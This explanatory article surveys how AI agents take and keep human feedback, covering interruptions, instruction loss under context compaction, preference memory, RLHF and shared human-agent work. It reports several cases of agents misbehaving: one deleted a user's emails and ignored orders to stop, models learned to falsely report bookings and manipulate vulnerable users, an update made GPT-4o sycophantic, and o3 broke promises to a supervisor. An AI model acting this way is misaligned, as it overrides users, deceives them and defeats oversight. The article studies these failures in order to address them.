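The user in InterruptBench always tells the agent exactly what it needs to know, but a real person may only say that something is wrong. The survey by Zou, Huang and colleagues lists four kinds of feedback. A passenger who dislikes a proposed itinerary could reject it (evaluative), change the date in the search form (corrective), tell the agent to prioritize total travel time over price (guidance), or scroll past the itinerary to a later flight (implicit).

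Feedback also differs in whether it covers a whole run or a single step. Consider a task with ten steps, each of which the agent gets right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The whole run succeeds with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. If the user only says "wrong" at the end, the probability that the fourth step was faulty is

$$P(\text{step 4 wrong} \mid \text{run wrong}) = \frac{0.05}{1 - 0.95^{10}} \approx 0.12.$$

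When the user tells the agent that the run failed, the probability that step 4 was wrong rises from 5% to only 12%, and the same is true of every other step. An agent that picks one step to redo will therefore usually redo one that worked. This is called the credit assignment problem, and it also affects methods that train agents on verdicts about whole runs.

The user could find the fault by judging all ten steps, but if a fault spoils everything after it, four checks are enough. The user checks the state of the work after step 5 to see which half contains the first fault, then keeps halving the remaining steps. Someone who catches a mistake at step 4 as it happens also saves the agent six steps of wasted work, but they have to be watching and understand the step well enough to judge it. For example, an agent that opens a page that seems irrelevant may be looking for the fare rules.

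More detailed feedback led to substantially better code in ReCode-H (2025), a benchmark of 102 coding tasks drawn from research papers. In each task, a simulated researcher comments on an agent's code over several rounds, at one of five levels of detail.

### How often people interrupt, and why

Anthropic's study uses Claude Code data from late 2025 to early 2026 to show how people supervise an agent in ordinary use. A turn, the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, typically lasts about 45 seconds, so many turns end before a user could usefully intervene. The longest turns leave much more time to intervene, and the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

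People who had used the agent for around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also more often turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission. They used it in over 40% of sessions by their 750th, compared with roughly 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions.

People can trust the agent more and also interrupt it more. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the permission prompt, and so has little reason to interrupt. Once the agent runs without prompts, interrupting is the main way to change its course. Anthropic interprets the figures as a move from approving actions one by one to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

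This change probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Suppose sessions with and without auto-approval have the same number of turns, and people's habits within each type stay the same. For the interruption rate to rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others. A gap that wide is possible, but experienced users probably also interrupt for other reasons. Anthropic suggests that they attempt harder tasks and have a better sense of when the agent needs them.

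Experienced users may also have differed from newer ones from the start. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. Other fields might show a different pattern, because software is unusually easy to test and review.

Claude also sorted 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

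### How an agent loses an instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended with "don't action until I tell you to," according to *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* in Tom's Hardware. The agent started deleting emails anyway. She told it twice, in different words, to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

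Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails.

The real inbox was large enough to fill the agent's context, which has a fixed maximum size. Agents handle this through compaction. The agent pauses while a language model summarizes the context, then resumes with the summary in place of the original. The agent can no longer see any instruction missing from the summary. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is now a routine part of long tasks, and systems often trigger it well before the context is full.

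Compaction can explain why the agent lost the original instruction, but not why it ignored two new orders to stop. The model has to interpret an order in the conversation like any other text, and may get it wrong. Software that ends the loop doesn't depend on the model. Other users told Yue that OpenClaw has a safeguard of this kind, which responds to a plain "stop". She presumably worded her orders differently.

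Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the inbox task in 100 sessions with an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the user's condition in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept the condition.

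Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 different instructions into long conversations, and the summaries kept only 17% on average. This figure probably exaggerates the problem for the best agents. Most of the summarising models were small or open ones, and the researchers had spliced many of the conversations together from separate ones. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked at 44 real coding sessions, where 81% of users' instructions survived the next compaction. The losses were very uneven:

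| Type of instruction | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6% |
| How to work | 36% |
| What to leave alone | 37% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. If the summary omits a feature, the agent can often recover it from the files it has already written, but an omitted instruction not to touch the payment code leaves no trace in those files. The omission is also easy to miss, because an agent can ignore such instructions and still complete the task and score well on a benchmark.

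Repeated compaction loses more instructions, because each new summary draws on the previous one. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 rules and the tenth left out 1.9, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. Lost rules didn't explain why agents began to cheat in this experiment, since the cheating started before the first compaction.

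### Making a correction last

Users can make an agent more likely to keep following an instruction by stating it emphatically and repeating it. In one test by Wang and colleagues, calling an instruction an important constraint raised its survival rate from 9% to 22%. In the inbox task, restating the condition just after compaction cut the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. But users can do this only if they know that compaction has just happened.

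A more dependable approach is to store instructions outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message and copy any lasting instruction into a separate register, which the software attached to the context after compaction. The register kept 90% to 95% of the instructions. When the agent had to choose between an action that respected the instruction and one that broke it, it chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time with the register and about 54% without it. Guessing would give 50%. After the incident, Yue's agent similarly saved her rule to a memory file that survives compaction.

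A register of plain sentences still leaves the model to decide how far each instruction applies, when it lapses and which one wins in a conflict. Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Authority Injection*, propose that the operator enter each correction as a typed rule, a form with fixed fields that software checks before the agent sees it. Their examples come from teams of robots, and the rules have three types:

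- A constraint states a limit the agent can't see, such as a robot's failing battery. It lasts until the operator lifts it or the job it concerns is finished.
- A priority makes a task or a class of tasks more urgent, and expires when the work is complete.
- A strategy says how to coordinate, for example by keeping the robots in separate areas. It lasts for the whole mission or a set number of planning rounds.

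The software places all active rules at the start of every prompt. Constraints outrank priorities, which outrank strategies, so an urgent job can't override the order to rest a robot with a failing battery. Within a type, a newer rule replaces an older one about the same robot or task. The agent can read the rules but has no tool for changing them. This ensures that a correction stays in the prompt, though the model can still fail to follow it.

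Tran and colleagues tested the method with nine language models in eight simulated robot scenarios, with mixed results. When one task was in a sealed room that no robot could reach, four models went from completing no tasks to 50% to 75%. In a scenario where robots had to move two loads in sequence, two models went from total failure to complete success, but one went from complete success to total failure and two others fell to half.

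The experiment doesn't show that typed rules last longer than ordinary messages, because the comparison group received no correction and the typed rules were in place before the first round of planning. A direct test would give two groups of agents the same correction partway through a long run, as a typed rule for one group and an ordinary message for the other, and count how many agents in each group still followed it after several compactions.

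## How do agents learn from feedback for later tasks?

Registers and typed rules can keep a correction in force for the rest of a run. To use the correction in later tasks, the system has to store it somewhere that outlasts the run. The software can save it as text in a memory outside the model and add it to later prompts, or developers can train the model on it. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. A memory takes effect immediately and applies to one user, who can read and correct it. Training usually changes the model for everyone, and nobody can delete a mistaken lesson directly from the weights.

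### Remembering what a user prefers

People who use a writing assistant often rewrite its drafts, and each rewrite contains information about what they wanted. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, designed an algorithm called CIPHER that turns these edits into short descriptions, such as "bullet points, brief". It measures the user's effort by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the user's version. The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new piece of writing:

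1. The software converts the context, such as the notes for an email, into a vector and finds the $k$ past contexts with the most similar vectors. It retrieves the preferences stored with them.
2. If there are several, a language model merges them into one description.
3. The agent writes a draft from the context and the description.
4. The user edits the draft, and the software computes the edit distance.
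5. If the distance exceeds a set tolerance, a language model infers the preference that best explains the edits. If not, CIPHER keeps the description it used, because a model that had no edits to explain would conclude that the user has no preferences.
6. The software stores the preference with the new context.

Suppose Tom's agent drafts an email to a colleague: "Dear Maya, The report is ready. Kind regards, Tom". Tom changes "Dear" to "Hi" and deletes "Kind regards", for an edit distance of 3, counting each word as one token. CIPHER infers that he likes informal emails without a closing phrase. The agent drafts his next email to a colleague that way, and he sends it unchanged, for an edit distance of 0. The third email is to a client, but the memory contains only emails to colleagues, so the agent again writes "Hi" and omits the closing phrase. Tom needs three edits to make the email formal.

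CIPHER has not yet saved the user any edits, because he would also have made six (3, 3 and 0) with an agent that never learned. It will start saving him edits when he next writes to a colleague or a client, provided it retrieves the right memory.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 documents per task, with GPT-4 as a simulated user whose preferences depended on the type of document. The best version for each task cut the total edit distance from 48,269 to 32,974 for summaries (32%) and from 31,103 to 8,391 for emails (73%). The distances were only 6,573 and 1,851 for an agent given the true preferences, so CIPHER achieved 37% of the possible reduction on summaries and 78% on emails. Methods that learned one preference for all documents did worse on summaries than no learning. In a small check, three people edited outputs to fit an assigned preference. Their edits averaged 211 tokens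 for CIPHER's outputs and 98 for those of the agent given the preference.

Agents can store whole procedures as well as preferences. Zou and colleagues describe AdaPlanner, a system that saves successful plans as skills for later tasks.

CIPHER learns only after the agent has produced something. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) combine corrections with questions in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*. Their agent checks its memory for a relevant preference, asks the user if it finds none, and updates the memory if the user corrects the result. In their example, Kate asks for her favourite drink and the agent learns that it is Coke. Later it brings her Coke when she is sleepy, and she explains that she prefers tea then.

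Liang and colleagues prove that the agent needs both corrections and answers to its questions. An agent that treats a preference as known has no reason to ask about it, so without corrections it can keep making the same mistake after the preference changes. With corrections, it makes at most one mistake per change. Questions help when the agent detects that a preference is missing. If each of $k$ questions divides the possibilities evenly among $m$ answers, the remaining chance of a mistake is at most $m^{-k}$. Over 200 tasks with three changes of preference and 100 ambiguous requests, asking two questions with four possible answers each per ambiguous request would limit the expected total to at most $3 + 100/16 \approx 9$ mistakes. This assumes that the user corrects every mistake promptly and accurately. On benchmarks for handling objects and shopping online, the agent learned faster and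 made fewer mistakes than versions with no memory or only one kind of feedback.

An irrelevant memory can do more harm when an agent takes actions than when it drafts emails. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as thrift or impatience, and then tasks where those traits shouldn't have mattered. The models chose worse settings for their tool calls at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. Neither prompt-based defences nor relevance filters fully solved the problem. Memory is also open to attack, because anyone who can write to an agent's stored history can steer a system that treats that history as true (*CAPTURE*, 2026).

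### Training on edits and comparisons

Developers can also use edits to train the model. According to *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), edits contain three kinds of feedback. The user's version is an example of what the agent should have written, the two versions together show which one the user prefers, and the amount of editing indicates how poor the draft was. Training can be combined with memory. In *PersonaEdit*, Huang, Chen and Yen (2026) personalised a model by changing its weights directly, and got better results when they also retrieved the user's history.

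But an edit may contain facts that the model had no way of knowing. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 medical encounters with AI-drafted notes. They estimate that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited contain at least one addition that the model's input didn't support. For example, a doctor might add a test result that arrived after the conversation. A model trained on such notes learns to write plausible test results even when it hasn't seen any.

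Jeong and colleagues trained a model on partly artificial edits to hospital discharge summaries. Training on all the edits made the model's summaries more like those of clinicians but also added unsupported content. When the researchers removed unsupported and purely personal edits before training, the model kept much of the improvement and largely avoided adding unsupported content. CIPHER is designed to store personal edits, such as a switch to bullet points, so a system could use it for those and train on the rest.

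Training can also use comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two outputs. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives every output a score $r$, and then train the main model to produce outputs with high scores. The Bradley-Terry formula connects scores to choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

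If $A$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. If people choose $A$ more often than that, training widens the gap between the scores.

For an agent that works over many turns, $r_A$ becomes the sum of the scores for each turn, and the credit assignment problem comes up again. If one run totals 5 and another 4, the formula gives 0.73 whether the extra point came from a good question in turn 1 or good code in turn 9. In a longer run, one judgment covers more turns and depends more on luck, such as what a website returned. Useful questions are especially hard to credit because they produce nothing of value until the agent uses the answers.

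### Rewarding a turn for what follows

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, address this with a critic, a second model that scores each turn. During training the critic sees the reference solution $c$, which the agent never sees. It can therefore recognise that a question concerns something the solution depends on. For a reply $a_t$ of $L$ tokens after the conversation $o_t$, the critic's score is

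$$A(o_t, a_t, c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the critic's probability for each token and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model it started from. A reply gets a positive score if training has made it more likely on average. Zhou and colleagues sum these scores for each run and train the critic on pairs of runs with the Bradley-Terry formula. To train the agent, they generate 16 replies at each turn, rank them with the critic, and make a reply from the top half more likely and one from the bottom half less likely.

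They tested the method on ColBench, where an agent has up to ten rounds of conversation with a simulated collaborator to write a Python function from an incomplete description. The function must pass ten hidden tests. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No extra training, no questions | 6.9% |
| No extra training, questions allowed | 22.4% |
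| Imitating successful runs | 28.2% |
| Comparing whole runs | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

With SWEET-RL, the small model solved 40.4% of tasks, the same as GPT-4o. Most of the advantage came from showing the critic the solution, since without it SWEET-RL did worse than a method that compares whole runs. This limits its use, because many real requests have no reference solution. SWEET-RL also needs a fair amount of data, and with 3,000 training runs it did worse than the method that compares whole runs.

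CollabLLM, a training method from Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, simulates what would happen after each reply. The conversation continues several times with a simulated user, and the reply earns the average score of these continuations:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j \mid t_j^h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{t_j^f}\left[R^*(t_j^h \cup \{m_j\} \cup t_j^f \mid g)\right].$$

Here $m_j$ is the reply, $t_j^h$ the conversation before it, $t_j^f$ a simulated continuation and $g$ the user's goal. The score $R^*$ is task success plus another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. The simulation runs only a few turns ahead to save computing time.

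In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another asks the user about these choices. A model that judged each reply alone for helpfulness scored the code higher. A measure of task success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Simulating the rest of the conversation gave the question a much higher score, because the conversations that followed it ended with working code.

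The CollabLLM variant that performed best in most tests made modest gains over the same small Llama model instructed to ask questions. Accuracy on hard maths problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the pass rate for code rose from 11% to 13%. CollabLLM's tendency to ask for clarification carried over to a different set of questions, where it asked about 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model. It also asked about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%, so it had partly just learned to ask more often.

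Wu, Galley and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. People took longest with the model that was only told to ask questions, and one user complained that it kept asking the same ones. A CollabLLM user also had to repeat information. The participants judged their own documents, so the study measures how satisfied they were with the help, which may differ from how good it was.

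### Learning to win approval

An agent trained on user approval learns whatever earns approval, which is usually good work but can also be flattery or a false report that the user can't check. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks for a flight and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it reported the error. Over a few rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip by mentioning the weather in New York.

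A minority of users can be enough to teach a model such behaviour. In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use, and only 2% rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in. A model that treats everyone alike would earn the most approval by giving sound advice, but one that can distinguish between users, as personalisation requires, can please both groups. The trained model learned to identify the vulnerable users from hints in their backgrounds, and it encouraged them to give in while giving the others sound advice.

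Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data, but even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. The examples also improved the model's results on public safety tests, which made the problem harder to detect. The second was to have another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about success and learned to discourage users from booking, which the filter was less able to recognise. The experiments used simulated users and conversations of only one or two exchanges, so they show that such training can teach manipulation but don't measure how often this happens in real products.

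OpenAI encountered a milder version of the problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

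Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't show that the model has become sycophantic. OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy before releases and to blocking a release over it even when users' ratings are good.

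In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when users eventually discover an error, as a passenger without a booking does at the airport, but it helps less when they never discover it. CollabLLM's simulations have the same limit. They estimate the final score better, but if that score rewards flattery, the training will reward it too.

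### When the grader is a program

Developers can avoid flattery by replacing approval with an automatic check, such as ColBench's hidden tests, but the model may then learn to aim for passing the check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training.

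The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other's described a grader that rewards honesty and OpenAI leaders who want the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. A model that cared only about its developers' wishes would break the promise less often when its documents said the leaders wanted honesty.

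| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. In tests of coding style, the grader's influence grew during training, while the influence of users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law relative to one another changed comparatively little, so the model had probably not just become more responsive to any document it read. But the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and training on invented documents might have changed the models in other ways.

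Ordinary safety training may not remove this tendency. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a model that follows the grader acts exactly like one that follows its developers, so training can't favour either. If developers penalise a lie, the model may learn only that this grader penalises lies. Højmark and colleagues suggest measuring the grader's influence throughout training as an early warning, but they haven't yet shown that this works. A model could also defeat the measurement if it detected that someone had implanted its beliefs.

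### When careless approvals become training data

Approvals people give while supervising an agent can also become training data. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this could create a feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because its summary reads well. If developers count the approval as a success, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review less likely, so later approvals are even less reliable. Heavy use of agents may also erode the skills people need to review agents' work.

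The argument depends on what kind of mistakes reviewers make. If tired reviewers approved bad plans at random, their approvals would mostly weaken the training signal. The danger comes when approval depends on how a plan is presented. Suppose reviewers approve 10% of bad plans with plain summaries and 70% of those with confident ones. The agent can then get seven times as many bad plans approved by switching from plain to confident summaries. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and don't test it, although experiments by Williams and colleagues show that a model can learn to exploit what users fail to see.

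Mitchell and colleagues propose checking approvals against independent evidence of careful review before training on them. For example, developers could plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. They could also check whether the agent's summaries become more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire, which would suggest that the agent is adapting to their fatigue. Neither check tests whether a particular approved plan was good, so developers would still need a measure of the result that doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion.

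## How do a person and an agent carry out a task together?

Some steps are easier for a person to do than to explain or check afterwards. For example, an airline passenger can pick a seat and type in a card number, then leave the agent to finish the booking. In co-execution, as this is called, the person and the agent each do some steps of the same task and hand control back and forth. They need a workspace that both can change, a rule for who acts next, a way to hand over control, and a way for each to find out what the other has changed. Without that last one, the agent might undo the passenger's seat choice.

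### Taking over and handing back

In Magentic-UI, the workspace is a web browser inside the interface. The agent clicks and types in it, and the user can do the same. Mozannar and colleagues describe three kinds of handover:

- The user takes over by acting in the browser. The agent gives up control immediately, and the interface tells the user that they are in charge.
- The agent asks for help. The Orchestrator treats the user as one more member of its team and can assign them a step, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors.
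- The user returns control by sending a message, which should mention anything they changed. The agent then resumes.

The Orchestrator uses a short description of the user to decide when to ask for help. According to the description, the user has access to the same browser, can't write or run code, and should be asked for help only after the other agents have done their best. Editing the description changes how readily the Orchestrator interrupts. Mozannar and colleagues chose the wording by trying the system out, because they had no data on when interrupting is the right choice.

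The twelve people who tried Magentic-UI often took over to correct mistakes, as when the agent looked up Monday prices for a weekend visit. Some also wanted to make a decision themselves, explore something related or keep a password private, reasons that would remain even if the agent made no mistakes. On returning to a task, one participant found the agent's summaries sufficient, while another struggled to tell what it had done in the meantime. Four participants wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there.

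Magentic-UI relies on the user to report their changes, while *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) records them automatically with a Chrome extension. The agent highlights the button it intends to press and explains why, then goes ahead after five seconds unless the user objects. If the user pauses the agent, the extension logs what they click and type. A language model removes irrelevant events and translates the rest into the same types of action the agent uses. When the user presses "resume", the agent receives a single history of its own steps and the user's.

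Three of the researchers tried CowPilot on 27 web tasks. The table shows average results with two models from 2024.

| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Person's steps | Agent's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 5.5 |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 0 | 7.0 |
| Person with Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.9 | 0 |

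People took 15% of the steps with GPT-4o and 47% with the much weaker Llama model. With GPT-4o, they took about one step per task instead of the ten they would have taken alone, but they also had to watch the agent's six steps closely enough to object within five seconds, an effort the step count leaves out. The six-point advantage over people working alone amounts to fewer than two of the 27 tasks. The people in the test had also built the system, so ordinary users might do worse.

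### Which steps should a person take?

Magentic-UI's instruction to ask only as a last resort is a rough judgement about the value of the user's time. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving*, turn this judgement into an optimisation problem. Their method, ReHAC, maximises

$$R = T - \lambda C,$$

where $T$ is the task reward, $C$ is the number of steps the human takes, and $\lambda$ is the price of each of those steps. A small language model, the collaboration policy, looks at the work so far and decides whether the human or the agent takes the next step.

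Feng and colleagues trained the policy in four stages:

1. Fourteen graduate students and an agent based on GPT-3.5 worked through 141 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. A coin toss decided who took each step. This produced about 2,000 runs, with many different divisions of labour for the same question.
2. For each point in a run, the researchers estimated $R$ for both choices from the runs that continued from there.
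3. They subtracted the average of the two estimates from each one. The result, called the advantage, is positive for the better choice.
4. They trained the policy to make choices with a positive advantage more often. Because the runs came from coin tosses and not from the policy itself, they weighted each choice by how much likelier the policy was to make it than the coin. They kept the weight between 0.7 and 1.3 to stop a few runs from dominating.

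Suppose that at some point the runs average $T = 0.7$ if the human takes the next step and the agent does the rest, and $T = 0.5$ if the agent does everything. At $\lambda = 0.08$, the human's step gives $R = 0.62$, which is above 0.5, so the policy learns to call on the human. At $\lambda = 0.3$, it gives only 0.40, so the policy learns to leave the step to the agent.

Feng and colleagues ran some tests with people and others with GPT-4 in the human role. The next table comes from a GPT-4 test on 100 questions with $\lambda = 0.08$. $T$ measures how closely the final answer matches the correct one, and the number of human steps is $C = (T - R)/\lambda$.

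| Who decides who acts | $T$ | "Human" steps per question | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: agent does everything | 0.224 | 0 | 0.224 |
| Nobody: human does everything | 0.548 | 3.9 | 0.239 |
| Coin toss | 0.427 | 1.9 | 0.273 |
| The agent, following a prompt | 0.405 | 1.4 | 0.293 |
| ReHAC's policy | 0.469 | 1.9 | 0.314 |

Assigning steps to the human by coin toss raised $T$ by 0.20 over the agent alone. ReHAC used as many human steps and scored 0.04 higher than the coin toss, so it chose better moments. In this test, having a more capable partner take half the steps raised $T$ much more than choosing which steps they took.

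The table also shows that the best arrangement depends on $\lambda$. Compared with the agent alone, ReHAC's policy gains 0.245 in $T$ for 1.94 human steps, which is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is below $0.245/1.94 \approx 0.13$. By the same reasoning, the human should do everything if $\lambda$ is below about 0.04. In practice the change is more gradual, because developers retrain the policy for each value of $\lambda$. In the tests with real people, the policy assigned steps to them less often as $\lambda$ rose from 0.06 to 0.10, and the answers became less accurate.

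The formula counts typing a password the same as an hour of research, and it leaves out the time a person needs to catch up on the agent's work. A designer could replace the step count with minutes of a person's time, but would then have to predict those minutes. Feng and colleagues also assume that people do better than the agent, which was reasonable with GPT-3.5 but is no longer safe. When the agent is better at a step, handing that step to a person lowers $T$ and also requires their effort.

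Mozannar and colleagues tested an agent with simulated users on the GAIA benchmark. With the agent and the user both running on GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when the user had a human-written solution plan for each question. The agent asked this user for help in only 10% of tasks, so even if every request had turned a failure into a success, the requests would explain less than half of the gain. The rest must have come from the user's other contributions.

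A second simulated user ran on a stronger model, o4-mini, but had no solution plans. The agent asked it for help in 4.3% of tasks and answered 42.6% of the questions. Knowledge of the task therefore helped more than extra reasoning ability, though few real users already have a written solution. The simulated user with the plans was supposed to give only hints, but it revealed the answer in about 6% of tasks.

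### Working without turns

In CowPilot, only one party acts at a time. Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Gym*, remove this restriction, so that an agent can look for hotels while its user rewrites the plan for the second day. Some parts of the workspace are shared, such as the text editor, and others are private, such as a search window. A person can see the shared parts change on the screen, but an agent has to receive the news as text. The software sends four kinds of notification:

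- A change to a shared part goes to everyone.
- A change to a private part goes only to its owner.
- A message goes to its recipients.
- A long period of inactivity triggers a notice to everyone, which prevents both parties from waiting for each other indefinitely.

On each notification, the best version of the agent first decides whether to act, send a message or wait.

Ninety-nine people worked with this GPT-4o-based agent in 150 sessions. Users compared the results with those of a fully autonomous agent that received only the initial request.

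| Task | Preferred the joint result | 95% confidence interval | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 86% | 76% to 96% | 3.8 |
| Analysing a table of data | 74% | 62% to 86% | 4.1 |
| Writing the related-work section of a paper | 66% | 53% to 79% | 3.1 |

The joint result benefited from everything users said after their first request, so some of these wins probably reflect better information rather than the sharing of steps. Still, between 21% and 32% of users' actions changed the shared workspace directly, and most of the rest were messages. The share of direct changes was highest for related-work sections, where users often had firm views about how to organise the papers and had to guide the agent step by step.

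Communication failed in 65% of the sessions. For example, agents worked without reporting progress or summarized their work poorly. In 40% of the sessions, the agent lost track of the situation, as when it repeated a question the user had already answered. Users made sure that every session still produced a result.

Simulated users helped less. Collaboration used up steps, and with a limit of 30, GPT-4o delivered a travel plan in 87% of tasks alone but 74% with a simulated partner. The plans it did deliver were better with a partner, scoring 0.67 on average compared with 0.59 alone. But if undelivered plans count as zero, GPT-4o's average falls slightly, from 0.52 alone to 0.49 with a partner, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rises from 0.57 to 0.64.

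Shao, Samuel and colleagues had professional travel planners and data analysts compare the system, which has no turns, with a version that locked the workspace during the agent's turn. In both tasks, 70% preferred to work without turns. The quality of the travel plans barely differed, at 0.84 without turns and 0.81 with them. Being free to act at any time seems to have improved the experience more than the results. Both versions used the same agent, and an agent trained to work in parallel might benefit more from the absence of turns.

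### When the user has to act

In technical support, users have to do some steps themselves. A phone company's agent can turn on roaming for a customer's account, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation with 114 support tasks. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, and a simulated customer, played by GPT-4.1, has 30 tools for a simulated phone. The agent can't see the phone, so it has to ask what the status bar shows, interpret the answer and tell the customer what to do next. The task succeeds only if the phone works at the end.

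GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. To separate reasoning from coordination, Barres and colleagues also gave the agent a written summary of the problem and control of both sets of tools. GPT-4.1's success rate then rose by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25, so many of the original failures were on problems the models could solve when they didn't have to work through someone else. In another test, the agent received the correct sequence of actions in advance and only had to get them carried out. This also raised success rates, more for o4-mini than for GPT-4.1.

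Longer tasks were hard in every setting. When the agent worked with the customer, its success fell almost to zero on tasks with more than seven actions. Controlling everything itself raised the agent's success by 30 to 40 points on short tasks but by less than 20 on long ones, so coordination wasn't the only obstacle.

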